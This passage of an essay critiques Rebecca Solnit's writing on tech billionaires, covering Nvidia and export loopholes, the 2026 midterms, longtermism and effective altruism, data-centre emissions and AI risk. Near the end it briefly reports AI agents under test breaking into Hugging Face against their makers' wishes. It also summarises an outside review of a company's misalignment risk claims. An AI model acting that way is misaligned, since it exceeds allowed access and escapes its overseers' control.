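Solnit sides with the objectors in Solano but against those in Atherton, although both groups were trying to stop new homes in a region where she blames high housing costs for much of the homelessness. She could defend the difference on the grounds that Atherton was deciding whether to let other people live near its existing residents, while the Solano investors wanted to found a city themselves, which is why she asks who would govern it. But she doesn't weigh that worry against the large benefit of tens of thousands of homes.

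### Washington and Nvidia

In her newsletter of 19 November 2026, Solnit extends the charge to the federal government, whose near-merger with Silicon Valley she calls typical of authoritarian rule. Her main example is Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after reports about his personal conduct. Musk's name came first on a petition to reinstate Huang, and the next names she shows are mostly shareholders and business partners. She comments that the industry was looking after its own.

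She also goes beyond her evidence when she states as fact that Huang "knowingly violated a US law" on selling chips to China. The historian Heather Cox Richardson, whom she quotes in support, describes a loophole in the law, which prohibits selling the chips to Chinese firms but doesn't stop them from renting the chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Using a loophole may be disgraceful, but it doesn't break the law. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. But Huang also told the senators that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled, and the lawmakers are still investigating.

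Solnit might reply that an official of an administration friendly to Huang is a poor witness for him. That is fair, but weakening his defence doesn't prove that he did what he is accused of. The affair better supports her argument about influence. Richardson notes that Trump revoked the Biden administration's attempt to close the loophole, and cites a New York Times report that a firm run by the sons of Trump's commerce secretary had invested in the South-East Asian data centres. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026) reports that the board, citing input from the government, reinstated Huang four days after Solnit's newsletter.

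Her other example is Starlink, Musk's satellite network. She accuses him of again manipulating it to hamper Ukraine's war effort. But according to the Guardian report she quotes, the US government manages the terminals in question, and the restrictions came as it pressed Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil facilities. If so, the government was using a private company's network for its own ends, which fits the idea of a near-merger but not that of one man acting as he pleases.

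The government can also act against the companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Partners in a merger don't usually restrict each other in this way. Solnit describes the industry's outlook as both feudalism and absolute monarchy, but these were rival systems, since kings like Louis XIV gained power by taking it from their nobles. Absolute monarchy fits the events of 2026 better. Like a courtier at Versailles, Musk lost favour when he fell out with Trump in 2025 and has since regained it.

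Other critics see the same alliance. *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (Taylor and desikan, 2026) discusses a book by Taylor and Naomi Klein that connects privately governed cities to the merging of corporate and state power more directly than Solnit does. Adrian Daub, whose book is the subject of Stanford's *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*, argues that tech companies have stopped making grand promises and are content to dominate the world, whereas Solnit thinks they still do both.

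### The midterms and "No Kings"

Solnit argues in the 2024 essay that nobody can really favour both democracy and billionaires, because democracy requires an equal chance to take part and great wealth gives its owners an enormous advantage. This objection to rule by a few doesn't depend on whether Huang is guilty or on Musk's temperament. Figures on political spending support her. The economist Paul Krugman reports that the number of American billionaires rose by 85% between 2010 and 2023, while their share of political contributions rose by 1,700%. As he points out, growth in their numbers therefore explains little of the increase. *F the Broligarchy* (Ryan, 2026) puts Musk's spending on the 2026 midterms at $366 million by mid-October, three-quarters of it since July. Corporations had spent $517 million, including $189 million from cryptocurrency firms and $60 million from big tech and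 AI companies.

Musk's side then lost heavily, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres, and voters sided against the data centres in all but one. Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, sees the election as a rejection of Silicon Valley's whole worldview. Ball (2026), in *The great American techlash*, argues that the tech leaders who had allied with Trump lost more than he did.

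Transformer is more cautious and finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about noise and electricity bills, much as the Andreessens were worried about noise and traffic. Even so, the results count against the strongest version of Solnit's claim, because people with an enormous advantage can evidently still lose. They may do better where fewer people are paying attention, as with the chip-rental loophole, which was never put to voters.

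Solnit had expected voters to matter. *Americans, This is Your Chance to Slap Down the Tech Broligarchs* (Solnit, 2026), a Guardian column published two weeks before the election, called it a referendum on the Republicans' alliance with the tech elite. She also saw an answer in "No Kings", a series of mass protests organized by the campaign group Indivisible and others. *The Democracy Vs. Oligarchy Showdown Is Here* (Solnit, 2026) describes the small protest she held with friends in Kamakura, Japan, during the October protests. The movement's main Instagram account went offline that day. She suspected that Meta, which owns Instagram, had done this on purpose, but she based her suspicion on reports about elections in Brazil, which don't show what happened to this account.

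She admits that most of the work she recommends is dull. Her example is Georgia, where patient canvassing helped elect two Democratic senators on 5 January 2021. Their votes later made the Inflation Reduction Act and its climate spending possible. The crowd that stormed the Capitol the next day got far more attention but failed to change the result of the presidential election.

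## Longtermism, effective altruism and the dangers of AI

Solnit names climate spending as the reward for the canvassing in Georgia, and she also turns to climate when people in the AI industry warn that their work could kill everyone. She thinks the damage AI does now should take priority over the damage it might do later. Longtermists argue for a different order of priorities, and their argument begins with a multiplication.

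### The longtermist calculation

Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a hundred years, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion, and extinction would prevent them all. Now suppose somebody could lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million:

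10¹⁶ lives × 1/100,000,000 = 100,000,000 lives

The result is an expected value, meaning the average gain over many gambles of the same kind. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, estimates that its best charities avert a death for roughly $5,000. At that price, a donor funding malaria nets would have to spend about $500 billion to do as much good. Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ a cautious figure. He arrives at 10⁵² when he includes space colonies and minds running on computers.

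The argument holds even under considerable doubt. Someone who values a future life at a hundredth of a present one still arrives at a million lives. Future people can't vote, sue or buy anything, so governments and companies have little reason to protect them, and a small effort on their behalf may achieve a lot. Many longtermists don't rely on tiny probabilities anyway. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance from AI at one in ten and from climate change at one in 1,000. He warns that any of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but errors of that size would not close the hundredfold gap between AI and climate change.

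### Where the calculation can fail

Nobody can measure a one-in-100-million change in the risk of extinction. A grant for AI research might lower the risk by that much, or it might speed up a dangerous technology and raise the risk by the same amount, in which case the calculation gives an expected loss of 100 million lives. This has arguably happened on a larger scale. People worried about AI's dangers helped to found both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Coxon accuses of racing towards disaster.

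Bostrom described a related problem himself in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger without a weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However little the man believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people would keep the wallet, which suggests they don't accept expected value as a guide when probabilities are very small.

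The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will survive nearly all the others. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If every century carried the one-in-six risk that Ord gives for the next one, humanity could expect to last about six centuries. At Bostrom's rate of a billion lives per century, that is 6 billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million would save 60 lives instead of 100 million. Longtermists reply that the danger is temporary, because people who survive the invention of AI and engineered diseases will have learned to control them. They may be right, but most of the 100 million lives then depend on a forecast about the next ten million centuries.

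Another objection is that people who may never exist shouldn't be counted. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't wronged that child, and on this view extinction would be terrible for the people it killed but not for those who were never born. This removes the 10¹⁶ future lives from the calculation and leaves the about eight billion people alive today. A one-in-ten chance of killing them all still amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a person can reject longtermism and keep AI near the top of their priorities.

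In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, complained that a small, unrepresentative group had defined existential risk and built techno-utopian assumptions into the definition. If a donor can claim that a grant will save 100 million lives, no vote on hospitals or housing could outweigh it. Their complaint is close to Solnit's worry about rule by a few, although hers arose from recall campaigns and farmland.

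### Bankman-Fried and the philosophers' critics

Sam Bankman-Fried took expected value more literally than most. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but the world's chance of surviving ten rounds is about one in 840. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, along with the longtermist fund he had set up, which MacAskill advised. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

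Effective altruists answer that their principles forbid what Bankman-Fried did. A few months before the collapse, MacAskill had written in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations in favour of doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice. This is a reasonable defence of the doctrine, but a weaker defence of the movement, which had welcomed Bankman-Fried's donations. Solnit avoids the question of whether the doctrine was to blame by treating him as an ordinary swindler, since someone who had never heard of expected value could have taken the same $8.6 billion.

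Others dispute the philosophy itself. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Crary objects that effective altruists try to judge the world as if from outside it. She thinks some injustices are visible only to people who live under them or who listen closely to those who do. A method that ranks projects by measurable results will therefore tend to favour handing out bed nets over changing the institutions that keep people poor. Her objection resembles Solnit's complaint about the quantifiable, but Crary's is a claim about moral knowledge.

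In a 2021 essay for Aeon, Torres quoted Bostrom's remark that even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argued that anyone who thinks on this scale can excuse almost any harm short of extinction, including climate change. The astrophysicist Adam Becker criticizes the tech elite on scientific grounds. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that their plans for Mars and for endless growth are physically hopeless. His objections seriously weaken the estimate of 10⁵² future lives but barely affect the estimate of 10¹⁶, which requires only Earth.

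Effective altruists can also point to their giving. GiveWell directed roughly $400 million in 2024, most of it to health programmes in poor countries. If all of that money did as much good per dollar as donations to the best charities, it would prevent about 80,000 deaths, mostly of young children. Crary could say that this does not address the causes of poverty, but anyone who accuses the whole movement of using the distant future to hide present suffering has to explain why so much of its money goes to people suffering now.

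### Solnit's reply to Coxon

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives toned this down in public. Solnit noticed that many readers took his warning for a publicity stunt, since destructive power is a form of power and some people find it exciting. The chief executives' sudden willingness to accept regulation met with similar distrust. By November Solnit was writing more bluntly that AI people seem to like the thought of a danger in "some exciting yet-to-be-realized sci-fi movie way" while they help cause the familiar danger of climate chaos.

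Solnit recommends an article by the historian Jill Lepore on Anthropic's prospectus. In an interview with Scientific American, Lepore discussed her view that such men read a lot of science fiction and read it badly. One of her examples is Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which kills people because they get in the way. The story is an odd one to find thrilling, since the machine has no malice or personality and the story is about a badly chosen instruction.

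Some people in the industry probably enjoy the drama, but that has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Merchant (2026), in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, mentions the suspicion of "doom marketing" and then asks the more awkward question of why companies that see even an outside chance of killing everyone are still building AI. The usual answer, which each company can give about the others, is that less careful people would build it anyway.

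Coxon's deadline weakens Solnit's contrast between looking ahead and looking at what is happening now. Anyone AI killed by 2030 would be alive today, so his warning doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. Meanwhile, many of the people climate change will hurt have not been born, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Climate campaigners have always asked voters to make sacrifices for those people, which is a longtermist request. Solnit has the stronger case on certainty, because we know that burning gas warms the planet, while Coxon's warning depends on a forecast about superintelligence. But it can be sensible to guard against an uncertain harm, as people do when they insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

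Her title, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, makes a much bigger accusation. A company that burns gas knowing the consequences is reckless with other people's lives, but that is different from wanting them dead. Torres (2025) makes a more literal case in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describing the AI industry's project as antihumanist and quoting an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should survive. Thiel did eventually say yes, and added that he wanted technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. That may alarm anyone who likes people as they are, but it is a wish to transform people, not to kill them.

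### The carbon footprint

Solnit's evidence on climate is stronger. She quotes the climate writer Bill McKibben, who calls a data centre "a device for burning natural gas". She also cites the journalist Michael Thomas, who reported that Amazon had acquired a site in Pecos County, Texas, for an AI campus with its own gas plant. The permits describe 35 turbines with a total capacity of 7.65 gigawatts. If the turbines ran at full power all year and emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, as an efficient gas plant typically does, they would emit about 27 million tonnes.

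The plant would be enormous even by the industry's standards. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply data centres worldwide by 2030. This site alone would account for about half of the lower figure and more than a quarter of the higher one.

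In November, Solnit quoted the Guardian's report that data centres' emissions would rise by 70% by 2030. The figure is accurate. It comes from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, cited in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026), which forecasts that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by then, twice as much as now. Gas will supply around 60% of that electricity in the United States and coal nearly half in China, while data centres in the European Union will get around 70% from renewables. The Guardian also reports that AI accounts for three-quarters of the growth in electricity use, with other online activity accounting for the rest.

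The size of a 70% rise depends on the starting point. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* uses earlier IEA data to put data centres at 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, rising to 1% in 2030, or 1.4% if the industry grows faster. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) puts their emissions at 180 million tonnes, out of a world total of 41.6 billion. A 70% rise would bring that to 306 million tonnes, roughly the United Kingdom's annual emissions.

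Solnit's comparison with "a big new nation" is fair, but a nation of that size still produces less than 1% of total emissions, so her statement that the companies are "doing their damnedest to destroy the earth" is unfair. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) reports a Harvard study's finding that the 400 largest American data centres emitted more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark, before the AI boom had really begun.

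The trend in the industry's emissions matters more than their share of the total. *IEA*, Evans's (2026) account of the same outlook for Carbon Brief, reports that the world's emissions may have peaked in 2025 but that the planet is still on course to warm by at least 2.4°C this century. Most other sources of carbon have to shrink, and an industry that plans to grow by 70% makes that harder.

Solnit calls the promise that AI will produce climate solutions a "glib excuse", and says the world already has the solutions it needs. IEA (2025) gives a high estimate of 500 million tonnes for data centre emissions in 2035, or 1.5% of energy emissions. It says that savings from using AI elsewhere could outweigh this if countries first overcome barriers such as a lack of policies and digitally connected equipment. Eco-Business reports that AI's energy use is outpacing these applications, so for now the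 evidence favours Solnit. But her point about existing solutions is a weaker objection than it sounds, because software that helps power grids or heating systems waste less energy is a way of acting on those solutions, as she asks.

### Thiel against Thunberg and Yudkowsky

Thiel opposes both longtermists who fear AI and campaigners who fear climate change. In his 2025 lectures on the Antichrist, he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of halting AI development, on the grounds that superintelligence would kill everyone. Musk, by contrast, has praised MacAskill's book, while Andreessen regards "existential risk" as a slogan of his enemies. These three members of the tech elite therefore don't agree on a common creed.

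Self (2026), in *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master*, raises a similar objection to Klein and Taylor's book. He thinks they mistake a loose convergence of Christian millenarians, nationalist politicians, tech oligarchs, fossil-fuel interests and survivalists for a single ideology, and then treat that ideology as the cause of what it describes. The objection applies less to Solnit because she mostly goes by what people do, and men who disagree about the end of the world can still fund the same recall campaign. It applies more when she writes about what "AI people" like, since Coxon was one of them until the week she wrote about him.

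Thiel's pairing also points to an alliance that Solnit obscures by presenting a choice between present and future harm. McKibben and Yudkowsky would be equally pleased by a ban on the Pecos County campus. They would disagree about a data centre that ran entirely on solar power, because it would solve McKibben's problem but not Yudkowsky's.

### Present danger and AI's usefulness

Events in 2026 have made the danger from AI seem less distant. In July, two months before Solnit's newsletter, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died, and the break-in was far from an extinction-level event, but it was a real case of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes.

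The best outside assessment of the larger risk, METR's *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), partly supports both sides. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, which supports Solnit's sense that the present catastrophe is elsewhere. But it reached this conclusion mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

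So it matters a great deal how capable the models are, and Solnit has a low opinion of them. She finds the uses of AI "for the most part questionable to disturbing". She mentions companies that had to rehire the people they had replaced, and a New Mexico lawyer whose brief cited witnesses that AI had apparently made up. In another case, CNN reported that an AI-assisted US military report wrongly placed nuclear components on a Chinese cargo ship, and a source said this "almost started a war". She also cites a lawsuit that accuses the insurer UnitedHealth of denying elderly patients care based on the output of a model that, the plaintiffs allege, has a 90% error rate.

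Despite these failures, AI has done extraordinarily well in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) covers a release with solutions or progress on 372 problems, from which the company withdrew three papers over a sign error. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859.

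Solnit could reply that few people will ever need the Riemann hypothesis, whereas a false report about a ship could kill thousands. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check a proof line by line, and no such check exists for a cargo report or a decision about a patient. Her examples show what happens when people trust AI where mistakes are hard to catch, but not that AI is weak. If it isn't, she has less reason to set Coxon's warning aside. METR's reassurance applied to what Anthropic's models could do in July, four months before the Riemann proof.
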